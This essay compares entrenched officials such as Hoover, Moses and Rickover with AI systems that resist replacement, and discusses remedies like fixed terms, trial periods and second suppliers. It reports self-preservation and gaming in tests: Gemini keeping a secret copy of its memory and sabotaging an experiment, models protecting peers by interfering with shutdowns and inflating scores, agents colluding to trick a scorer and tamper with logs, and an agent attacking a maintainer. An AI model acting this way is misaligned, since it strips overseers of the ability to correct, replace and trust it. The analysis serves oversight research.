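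A system that could preserve itself beyond its operator's reach would be more like Hoover. In another simulation, an operator told Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro to wind up its work before a shutdown. Gemini copied its memory files to a public site and asked readers to make copies. When the operator told it to remove the files, it removed the visible request but kept a secret copy. Saved notes do nothing until somebody runs a model on them. Lynch and colleagues were searching for failures and do not say how often this one occurs.

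AI agents can already reach an audience. Lynch and colleagues describe a real incident in which an agent proposed a change to matplotlib, a widely used program for drawing graphs, and a volunteer maintainer rejected it. The agent then published a personal attack on him to make him reverse the decision. The agent had no post to defend, but the incident shows that an agent with ordinary internet access can try to punish a person for saying no.

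A model can even acquire a reputation for being dangerous, since a manager who has read about the 96% figure may wonder what the firm's email assistant has seen. But that reputation gives the manager a reason to choose a different model before giving the assistant access to any email.

### The users who wanted GPT-4o back

On 7 August 2025 OpenAI made GPT-5 the standard model in ChatGPT and withdrew GPT-4o from most users. *The User Side of AI Model Lifecycles* (Wu, 2026) reports that GPT-4o had been the standard model for 451 days, longer than any other except ChatGPT's original one. OpenAI had GPT-4o write its own eulogy at the launch demonstration, which suggests the company did not expect much opposition.

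Within hours of OpenAI replacing GPT-4o with a new model, thousands of users were posting petitions and protests. One student told OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, that the new model was "wearing the skin of my dead friend". Within days, Altman restored GPT-4o for paying customers.

In *Please, don't kill the only model that still feels human*, Lai (2026) analysed 1,482 English-language posts from nine days of the protest. About 27% expressed an attachment to GPT-4o, and 13% described depending on it, for example in creative work. Many users also objected to having no choice, which Lai concluded turned private complaints into a collective protest about rights. The difference between these objections matters for entrenchment because offering some other choice may satisfy people defending their right to choose but may not satisfy people mourning a companion. But the posts came from only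 381 accounts, so they show what the protesters cared about, not how most users felt.

OpenAI was the principal here, and the users were supporters who could hurt OpenAI by complaining or cancelling their subscriptions if it removed GPT-4o. They kept the model available for about six more months. On 29 January 2026 OpenAI (2026) announced that it would retire GPT-4o from ChatGPT, saying that only 0.1% of users still chose it each day. In *Panicked about losing GPT-4o, some ChatGPT users are building DIY versions*, Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026) estimated that this was about 100,000 people, assuming 100 million daily users. Entrepreneur reports that more than 21,000 people signed a petition. OpenAI retired the model on 13 February anyway.

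Wu collected 61,846 posts by 6,270 accounts between August 2025 and March 2026 and found the most activity around GPT-4o's final retirement, which makes the second protest the larger one. The amount of protest therefore did not decide the outcome. By February, OpenAI had made its newer models warmer and let users choose a friendly tone, and most people had switched. OpenAI also had more to gain from removing GPT-4o because several wrongful-death lawsuits mentioned the model, although the company's announcement did not refer to them.

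Some users tried to build their own replacement through the API, which lets programmers connect their software to OpenAI's models. OpenAI's *Retiring GPT-4o and other ChatGPT models* confirms that GPT-4o remained available there. But Wu reports that four days after the retirement, OpenAI also withdrew the API version that matched the later GPT-4o in ChatGPT, and kept an unchanging version from November 2024.

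### Is an attached user the same as a patron in Congress?

Hoover's patrons in Congress could fight for the FBI's budget, and Steven Spielberg could take his films away from Warner. A GPT-4o user could only cancel a subscription. If all 100,000 users had been paying $20 a month and had left together, OpenAI would have lost $24 million a year. That is a real cost, but it wouldn't have given any single user a say in the decision.

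Hoover could also choose his patrons and tell them when he needed help. GPT-4o could only answer people who wrote to it, though it had an enormous number of conversations. *Empathy Is Not What Changed* (2026) cites one researcher's warning that a model built for emotional attunement can influence its users to actively oppose its retirement. The model doesn't need to intend this. A company may train a chatbot to be warm because customers like it, and later find that those customers resist its retirement.

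Wu's figures suggest how strong such ties can be. Of the 22,879 posts that gave a reason for keeping GPT-4o, 37% mentioned trust or the relationship, and 28% mentioned the lack of an equivalent alternative. Only 11% mentioned personal support or a shared history, but most of those also mentioned trust. That trust resembles the kind behind an implicit contract. But the average account posted nearly ten times, so a small number of committed users may have shaped the percentages. Wu also used GPT-4o mini, a smaller relative of the retired model, to classify the posts.

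People can become attached to things they don't regard as people. The psychiatrist Andrew Gerber told Quiroz-Gutierrez that they also form strong feelings for cars and houses. An AI system can therefore have a substitute for popularity without any recognised social position. *The GPT-4o Shock* (2025) considers why companies might keep such systems running longer than is technically optimal. GPT-4o's six extra months fit this concern, but they also show that scattered supporters have little power once the principal has a successor that most of them will accept.

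A system with fewer but more powerful admirers might be harder to replace. If a minister relies on one AI adviser every evening and likes talking to it, the minister's authority would protect it from officials who want to replace it, even if the public had never heard of it. That would be closer to the protection Hoover got from his friendship with Johnson.

### Other AI systems as allies

AI systems might also support one another, as workers do in a union. *Peer-Preservation in Frontier Models* found that every model it tested, including GPT 5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5, sometimes acted to protect another model, though nobody had given them this goal. They slipped errors into their answers, interfered with shutdowns, pretended to accept their developers' aims, and copied another model's weights. Yang's *From Self-Preservation to Peer-Preservation* adds that models inflated other models' scores.

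The researchers are not sure why the models protected one another. They suggested the models may be imitating human concern for others, avoiding harm to other agents in general, or showing something like solidarity (Fortune, 2026). The behaviour became more common when the models knew that others existed in the scenario. Like the blackmail tests, these were experiments, and they don't show how often AI systems protect one another in actual use.

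Lynch and colleagues tested a subtler form of protection. They gave AI judges 18 transcripts in which Claude Sonnet 4.6 had refused an operator's instruction on ethical grounds, and asked whether it had complied. The correct answer was always no. When they told Claude Opus 4.8 that developers would use a "no" to train such refusals out of future models, it was wrong in 74% of 90 attempts. When they told it that developers would use a "yes" this way, it was wrong in only 3%. Given the first instruction, GPT-5.5 was wrong in 11% and Gemini 3.1 Pro in 1%, though the transcripts concerned matters that Claude models treat as especially important. A stricter definition of compliance cut every Claude judge's error rate to 23% or less.

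These judges were defending a way of behaving, not another system's position. But a principal who relies on such a judge to compare an incumbent with a possible successor could unknowingly underestimate G, the gain from replacing the incumbent. This could happen without two Claude models communicating, since similar training may give them the same preferences.

AI agents have also cooperated on a large scale without permission. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) examines an incident in which OpenAI's agents hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. Greenblatt (2026) writes in a short summary of the investigation that about 1,200 agents in separate test environments used an unsanctioned message board in July 2026. They spent days working on ways to trick the program that scored their test,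 and tried to tamper with logs. At least one agent judged the activity malicious and refused to join.

The incident is strong evidence that agents can find one another and divide up a task, but weak evidence that they form alliances to resist removal, because these agents were trying to get their cheating past a scorer, not to keep anyone in a post. The three investigators also worked at OpenAI for only six days in total.

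Even a willing AI ally may be of little use. When an operator retires a model, all its copies go together, so none is left to defend the others as Hoover's friends in Congress could have defended him. A model from another company would survive, but it can affect the decision only through the access people have given it. It could do a great deal if it scores the candidates or controls the shutdown software, but almost nothing if it only answers customers' questions about parking.

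### Borrowing a person's standing

An AI without standing can try to work through someone who has it. In a simulated Anthropic office created by Lynch and colleagues, Claude Opus 4.5 found that the company was about to publish a misleading safety result. It raised this with the staff responsible and then with the company's leaders, who said they had seen the evidence and were confident in the result. After publication, it tried to email outside auditors, but the system blocked the message.

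The model then turned to Jenny, a junior researcher who could post in a channel shared with other companies. It gave her documents, told her outsiders were relying on the result, and offered help if she decided to act. It also warned her about the risk to her job and said it would not ask her to sacrifice her career. She eventually asked for help with the wording and posted a harmless-looking question the model had drafted, so readers saw a researcher asking about methods.

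Another AI model played Jenny and her colleagues, so the case doesn't show that a real employee would have agreed. Opus 4.5 also wasn't trying to keep its post. But an incumbent could resist removal the same way, by finding the employee most worried about a new system and supplying the arguments. In August 2026 the UK AI Security Institute reported that an agent had used false identities to pressure a software maintainer, who refused.

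A real person is a better source of standing than an invented one, because colleagues can meet her and check who she is. But the AI system then depends on her willingness to speak. If she changes her mind, it has no reputation of its own to rely on.

The standing an AI system earns for itself is just as easy to lose. In another simulation by Lynch and colleagues, Gemini 3.1 Pro had worked on a project for two months and become its "de facto technical lead through competence, not formal appointment". After it objected twice to an experiment, the project leader restricted its posting in the team's discussion. Gemini couldn't raise the matter informally, as a human technical lead could have done over lunch, and in 11 of 20 runs it secretly undermined the experiment.

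### Tenure, legal rights and honour

A civil servant with tenure can demand a hearing and sue if the government denies it, but an AI system can't, because no major legal system treats it as a legal person that can hold rights or sue in its own name. In related patent cases, Stephen Thaler named his AI system as the inventor, but a United States appeals court ruled in 2022, and the UK Supreme Court in 2023, that an inventor must be a human being. Idaho and Utah have passed laws that rule out legal personhood for AI. Even Parra-Orlandoni and colleagues, who call some AI systems a fourth actor in society, explicitly do not attribute personhood to them.

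Other parties can assert rights that happen to keep a system in place. If a city has signed a five-year contract for an AI service, the provider can demand payment if the city leaves early, and the city can complain if the provider withdraws a model before the contract allows. Users may have rights as consumers. In Wu's study, 29% of the posts that gave a reason appealed to users' rights or to fair treatment. But each of these parties would be asserting its own interest. For example, the provider could collect its fee from the city and still replace the model.

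At present, any legal protection against an AI system's removal belongs to the people and companies around it, but a legislature could change this. Companies are already legal persons that act through their directors, and in 2017 New Zealand gave legal personality to the Whanganui River, with two guardians to act on its behalf. If a law appointed a guardian for an AI system and let the guardian contest its removal, the system would have a real legal protection of its own.

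Personal honour protected Hoover too, since Nixon found it hard to tell an old friend to his face that he should go. OpenAI called retiring models "never easy", but it could retire GPT-4o with a notice on its website, without a face-to-face conversation. An operator who has grown fond of a system may hesitate to retire it, but because of their own feelings rather than because other people expect them to respect its rank or dignity.

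### The tactics compared

The table's last column describes the AI system itself, not the company that provides it. "Partly" means the system meets the condition only in some settings, usually because an operator has given it access or stopped checking its work.

| Tactic | Condition it needs | Does an AI system have it? |
|---|---|---|
| Making work hard to follow | A successor would understand the work less well than the incumbent | Partly: another AI system can often explain or rewrite it |
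| Hoarding know-how | A memory that nobody else can copy or question | Partly: operators can copy notes, but training may not transfer to a rival's model |
| Keeping sole access, as Childs did | Control of a password or tool that the principal can't recover | Partly: only if the operator gives it such control and keeps no other way in |
| Controlling repairs or another uncertainty | Others need the skill and can't find it elsewhere | Partly: rival models can usually learn the task |
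| Taking over work that superiors avoid | The principal would rather not do the work | Has it, until the principal uses another system |
| Staying midway through a project | A say over when new work begins | Partly: operators usually assign the tasks |
| Controlling what the principal learns | The principal relies on the incumbent's reports | Partly: logs exist, but people may not read them |
| Investing in assets tied to oneself | Control over spending, and assets that suit a successor less | Partly: it may choose tools and formats, but the provider often benefits more |
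| Making implicit contracts | People trust a promise because of who made it | Partly: users trust a familiar model, but only its operator can keep most promises |
| Making an explicit threat | A secret, an audience, and time to act before removal | Partly: models have done this in tests |
| Relying on unspoken fear | A feared reputation and the ability to act after removal | Lacks it, unless it can keep running elsewhere |
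| Doing favours that compromise the principal | Evidence that becomes more dangerous after removal | Lacks it in most cases, because stopping the system silences it |
| Winning popular support | Many people who would protest or leave | Partly: GPT-4o's users delayed its retirement |
| Having a powerful patron | An ally with a vote, a budget or authority over the decision | Partly: a senior official could become attached to it |
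| Influencing who judges or succeeds it | A say over directors, evaluators or rivals | Partly: AI judges may favour similar models |
| Acting together with colleagues | Allies who can impose a cost and survive the removal | Partly: agents cooperate, but copies go together |
| Using tenure or other legal rights | Legal personhood, or someone entitled to act for it | Lacks it |
| Relying on personal honour | A dignity that others expect the principal to respect | Lacks it |

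## How entrenched officials were removed, and which remedies fit AI systems

J. Edgar Hoover died in office, so his career doesn't show how a principal can remove an entrenched official. Robert Moses and Hyman Rickover, two American officials of the same era, did lose their posts, though governors and presidents had found it easier to keep them for decades.

### Robert Moses and the bondholders

Moses built many of New York's parkways, bridges and public beaches without ever winning an election. He held as many as twelve posts at once. The most valuable was the chairmanship of the Triborough Bridge and Tunnel Authority, whose tolls brought in tens of millions of dollars a year. The authority sold bonds backed by the tolls. Moses used the revenue to build more toll projects instead of paying off the debt, and he rarely had to ask the city or the state for money.

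The bonds also protected Moses legally. New York had written its promises to the bondholders into state law, including one that still appears in Public.Law's *N.Y. Public Authorities Law Section 563* under the title "Agreement of the state". The United States Constitution forbids states to impair contracts, so the legislature could not safely dismantle the authority without the bondholders' consent. This was L, the legal part of the removal cost, although the right belonged to the bondholders and not to Moses.

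Moses lost his popularity first. He had often got his way by threatening to resign because, according to the student paper *How The Sound Was 'Saved'*, no governor wanted to be "the one to fire Bob Moses". In late 1962 Governor Nelson Rockefeller asked him to give up the chairmanship of the State Council of Parks. Moses offered to resign from all five of his state posts, expecting Rockefeller to back down, but Rockefeller let him go. Moses then ran the 1964 World's Fair, which lost heavily. The Village Voice's *New York’s Master Builders* reports that the city recovered none of the $24 million it had invested.

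By then Rockefeller had more to gain from taking over Triborough, because he wanted its surplus for public transport. Professor Nerdster's *Chapter 49*, a chapter summary of Robert Caro's biography *The Power Broker* (1974), puts the cost of Rockefeller's transport plan at $6.5 billion over five years. *Rockfeller proposes what would become MTA*, a set of notes on 1966 newspaper reports, records that he designed the plan to avoid legal questions about the bondholders' rights.

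The governor overcame the legal obstacle through his brother, David Rockefeller, the head of Chase Manhattan Bank. The bank acted for the bondholders, and it agreed with the governor on the merger. Accounts differ on whether the bondholders had already sued by then. Moses could still have had the authority challenge the merger in court, and Professor Nerdster thinks he would probably have won. But the governor promised him a role in the new body, so Moses dropped his opposition and even spent Triborough money campaigning for the plan.

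On 1 March 1968 the new Metropolitan Transportation Authority absorbed Triborough, and Moses lost his chairmanship. He became a consultant on $35,000 a year, with no authority. The law had not changed. He lost his position because the bank that could have enforced the bondholders' rights chose not to, and because he gave up his own chance to fight in exchange for an unwritten promise. If the governor's brother had not been at the bank, the governor might have had to pay the bondholders or spend years in court.

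### Admiral Rickover and the waivers

Rickover led the development of the US Navy's nuclear-powered submarines. The Navy normally retired captains it had not promoted within thirty years. Time's *Hyman George Rickover* reports that after the Navy passed him over in 1952, a Senate committee refused to promote 39 other captains until the Navy included him. According to a history published by the U.S. Department of Energy, the Navy secretary then ordered a special selection board, and the board did what the secretary wanted.

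Rickover faced mandatory retirement in 1964, but he persuaded one president after another to let him stay for two more years. This had little effect on other officers. A congressional discussion published by Naval History and Heritage Command notes that he was formally on the retired list, so he didn't count towards the limit on senior officers. He was protected mostly by S, the anger that his allies in Congress could direct at a president or a Navy secretary.

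By 1981 there were more reasons to replace him. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Once a Visionary, He Later Took On Reactionary Role*, they included his feuds with contractors, his meddling in other Navy programmes, his arbitrary treatment of officers, and the Soviet Union's lead in most areas of submarine technology, though American submarines were still quieter and had better sonar. Navy secretary John Lehman recommended that the 81-year-old admiral retire, as Time reported in *Newest Sub, Oldest Sailor*. In November the Pentagon announced that President Reagan had decided to replace him.

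Only three members attended Rickover's last appearance before a congressional committee, on 28 January 1982. Attendance at one hearing is weak evidence, but it fits the view that S had fallen while G, the gain from a successor, had risen. His final waiver lapsed three days later, according to The New York Review of Books.

Reagan therefore could remove Rickover by leaving his waiver unsigned. President Johnson had exempted Hoover from retirement indefinitely, so any later president would have had to act to remove him. An expiry date was not enough by itself to remove Rickover, though, because presidents renewed his waiver for about 18 years while Congress wanted him to stay.

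### Fixed terms and scheduled replacement

The day after Rickover's last waiver lapsed, Reagan signed an order giving future heads of the nuclear-propulsion programme eight-year terms. In 1976, Congress had limited FBI directors to a single ten-year term. A fixed term lets a principal let an incumbent go without accusing him of anything, which lowers both L and S.

The FBI limit has rarely been tested. Only one director, Robert Mueller, has served the full ten years, and in 2011 Congress passed a special law to keep him for two more. President Obama had asked for continuity while other security agencies were changing their heads. But the extension needed a vote of both houses and had an end date, while Johnson had needed only his own signature to exempt Hoover. A fixed term also removes some good incumbents, and an official who is about to leave may find it harder to keep discipline, as Nixon's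 adviser John Ehrlichman said of Hoover.

An operator can set a replacement date for an AI system in the same way, so that the system is replaced before W, the work lost in a change, cancels out the gain from a successor. Suppose undocumented settings and staff habits add 2 units to W every month, and a successor would bring a gain of 30. After 15 months, the operator no longer gains by switching. If it replaces the system every 12 months, W never exceeds 24.

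AI companies already retire models regularly. According to Anthropic's *Model deprecations*, the company gives at least 60 days' notice before it retires a publicly released model. It retired eight models in 2026, five of them 12 to 14 months old. It recommends a replacement for each, advises customers to test the replacement well before the retirement date, and lets them download a list of where they still use the old model.

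Unlike the FBI's limit, these dates are only the earliest on which Anthropic might retire each current model, usually a year after release. It sets no latest date. Anthropic also retires models to free capacity for new ones, not to keep customers from becoming dependent. All the replacements it recommends are its own models, so a customer could follow the schedule for years without learning how hard it would be to leave Anthropic.

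### Compulsory leave and trial periods

American bank regulators advise banks to make employees in sensitive jobs take at least two consecutive weeks off each year. Some frauds need daily attention to stay hidden, and a colleague who takes over the work may notice what is wrong. Jérôme Kerviel, whose concealed trades cost the French bank Société Générale €4.9 billion in 2008, had taken only four days off in 2007. His case illustrates why a bank might worry about an employee who rarely takes leave, though one case can't show how many frauds compulsory leave prevents.

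Leave also reveals when an organisation depends on one person, even if that person has done nothing dishonest. If Terry Childs had spent two weeks in 2007 without access to San Francisco's network, his managers would probably have found out that nobody else had the passwords. The organisation loses some output while the person is away. The Danish firms whose chief executives spent ten days in hospital lost about 6% of their average profitability. That is a rough upper estimate for planned leave, which should do less harm because colleagues can prepare for it.

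For an AI system, the equivalent is a trial period without it. A city that uses AI to answer letters about parking fines could give the letters to another company's model for one week, to test whether it could change provider, and to clerks for another week, to test whether it could stop using AI for the job. The city could also have a replacement model answer copies of the letters while the old system keeps working. This avoids most of the disruption but doesn't test whether any clerk still knows the rules.

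A chief executive may take succession planning as an insult and retaliate. An operator can avoid that problem with an AI system by not telling it about the trial, as long as the system can't read the emails in which people discuss the trial.

Since January 2025, the European Union's Digital Operational Resilience Act has required banks and insurers to have tested plans for leaving technology suppliers that support critical functions. This rule would normally cover a rented AI model that decides on loans. But a plan that passes its test on paper can still fail when a bank has to move millions of decisions in a month.

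### Rotation and a second supplier

Rotating officials between posts gives them less time to build private knowledge and personal followings. It also loses some of what they have learned, and it can shift power to whoever stays. In the state mental hospital that Thomas Scheff studied, the doctors served only briefly and the attendants gained much of the control over patients. A ministry that rotates its department heads every three years may likewise make their permanent secretaries harder to replace.

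Rotating instances of one AI model achieves very little, because each has the same training. An operator would have to rotate between different companies' models or give a second supplier a regular share of the work. If the second model handles a tenth of the parking letters all year, the city knows its error rate and has already connected it to the necessary files. This requires a second contract and two sets of tests, and it leads to some inconsistency between answers. In Emerson's terms, the city gains an alternative, which also strengthens its position when the first supplier raises its price.

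A second supplier doesn't protect a city that has lost confidence in AI altogether. For that it needs people.

### Usable records and retained human skill

Written procedures and shared passwords would have protected San Francisco from Terry Childs, but only if somebody had tested them. An outdated manual can be worse than none, because managers may trust it and not discover that it is wrong until they need it.

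An operator can test an AI system's records by giving them to a different company's model and having it do next week's work. If the second model repeatedly needs more information, the records are incomplete. Repeating the test every few months takes some computing and a person's time to judge the results. The test works poorly for rare cases, which may not come up while it runs.

Human skill is harder to preserve than a file. A firm builds up what Rohde calls capability debt when it maintains today's output by weakening the skill and apprenticeships it will need later. His argument suggests that an operator should count the people who can still do the job unaided, as well as the tasks completed.

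A firm could therefore have its accountants prepare 5% of the accounts by hand. If a hand-prepared account costs €100 more than an AI-prepared one and the firm prepares 2,000 accounts a year in total, the practice adds €10,000 a year. That may be cheap compared with rebuilding a department, but a competitor that doesn't pay it will have lower costs every year until something goes wrong.

### Outside inquiry

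An inquiry can lower H, the harm an incumbent might do, because nobody can threaten to reveal what investigators have already published. It can also correct a principal's estimate of G by exposing bad work. Weber wanted parliaments to have the power to investigate officials, but the Church Committee examined Hoover's record only after his death. Presidents who had used the FBI for their own purposes had a reason to avoid an inquiry while he was alive.

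An AI developer can have a similar conflict of interest if an investigation might embarrass it. Developers do sometimes let investigators in, as with the outside inquiry into OpenAI's agents and the Hugging Face hack in 2026. But the three people who worked there for six days could examine only part of what had happened. An inquiry also takes staff time and may expose customers' data. To learn whether an AI system had obstructed its replacement, investigators would need records from before the operator announced the change, so the operator has to keep them.

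### Limiting what an incumbent can build

Shleifer and Vishny recommend remedies that a board can use even when it can't judge each project. One is capital rationing, which means giving a manager less money than he could profitably invest. Companies often do this to their divisions by fixing a budget or requiring a higher return than the money costs. For example, a division might have to show an expected return of 12% on money that costs the company 8%.

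A fixed budget slows the manager down, so his superiors can see how one investment turns out before they pay for another. It also gives him less reason to lobby for every project or distort its figures. But some good projects never get funding.

The worked example from their model shows why a rough limit can be enough.

| Limit on investment | Firm's value before the manager's pay |
|---|---|
| None (he invests 4.41) | 0.63 |
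| 2.00 | 1.39 |
| 1.44 | 1.44 |
| 1.00 | 1.40 |

A board that set the limit far too high or too low would still recover most of the loss. The same limit would do more damage at a firm with much better opportunities.

An AI agent makes comparable investments when it sets up new tools, file formats and automated processes. An operator could let it create ten such processes, then have another system run them before allowing more. The operator could also refuse to let any agent hold the only password. These limits slow down work, including work that would have been harmless.

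### Severance pay and Anthropic's promises to retired models

Generous severance pay gives a manager less reason to make himself irreplaceable, because he loses less by leaving. Shleifer and Vishny suggest that a board can prevent many entrenching investments by offering a chief executive such pay or some protection from competition for his job. But they also list golden parachutes, large payments to executives who lose their posts, among the contracts that entrench managers, because the firm has to pay to remove an executive who has one.

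Severance pay can lower or raise the cost of removing a manager. If it adds 3 to L but persuades him not to add 8 to W, the principal's removal cost is 5 lower than it would have been without severance pay. If he entrenches himself anyway, the cost is 3 higher. Severance also has to offer something the incumbent wants. Nixon's staff planned to offer Hoover a medal and a dinner, but he wanted to stay director.

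Anthropic's *Commitments on model deprecation and preservation* (4 November 2025) may be the closest thing to severance for an AI system. The company promised to keep the weights of all its publicly released models, and of models in significant internal use, for at least as long as the company exists. It also promised to interview each model before retiring it and to record any preferences about future models, but it did not promise to act on them.

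The first reason Anthropic listed was safety. In fictional test scenarios, Claude Opus 4 argued for its own continued existence when it faced replacement, especially by a model that didn't share its values. It preferred ethical means but misbehaved when it had no other option. Anthropic hopes to reduce such behaviour partly through training and partly by making retirement less objectionable to models. Its other reasons included the interests of users and researchers and, most speculatively, the possible welfare of the models.

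There is a reasonable case for the policy. Storing weights costs little, while the cost of keeping models available to the public grows roughly in proportion to the number of models. Stored weights also make replacement less risky, because the company can bring back an old model if its successor turns out badly. In *Anthropic Commits To Model Weight Preservation*, Mowshowitz praised the promises as going beyond anything he had seen at other AI companies. Some readers of the post wanted more, and one suggested restarting old models from time to time.

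The evidence that the promises reduce resistance is much weaker. Anthropic's announcement reports no experiment comparing models that know about the promises with models that don't. Preservation may also not address a model's reason for resisting. If a model resists because its successor has different values, storing its weights won't stop the successor from acting on those values. The promises can also influence a model's behaviour only if the model treats them as credible, and the Moses case gives it a reason for doubt, because he gave up a good legal case for a promise that Rockefeller didn't keep.

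Anthropic's *An update on our model deprecation commitments for Claude Opus 3* explains that the company retired Opus 3 on 5 January 2026, the first full retirement under the policy, but kept it available to paying users and, on request, to programmers. In its interview, the model expressed interest in sharing its reflections, so Anthropic gave it a weekly newsletter for at least three months. Staff review the essays but don't edit them. The model also said it was at peace with its retirement, though Anthropic acknowledges that the interview setting and a model's trust in the company can bias such answers.

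The Decoder's *Anthropic can't stop humanizing its AI models* took a sceptical view of all this. Anthropic chose Opus 3 partly because many users loved it, and for entrenchment that reason matters more than the interview or the newsletter. The company has not promised the same to other models, so a popular model got continued access that less popular ones did not. That could strengthen users' belief that protest or affection can keep a model running, and so raise S at the next retirement.

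Asking a retiring model what it wants from future models also carries some risk if the company starts to follow the advice. New chief executives at American companies were less likely to close their predecessors' failing businesses when the predecessor stayed on as chairman. Anthropic limits this risk for now by recording a model's preferences without committing to follow them.
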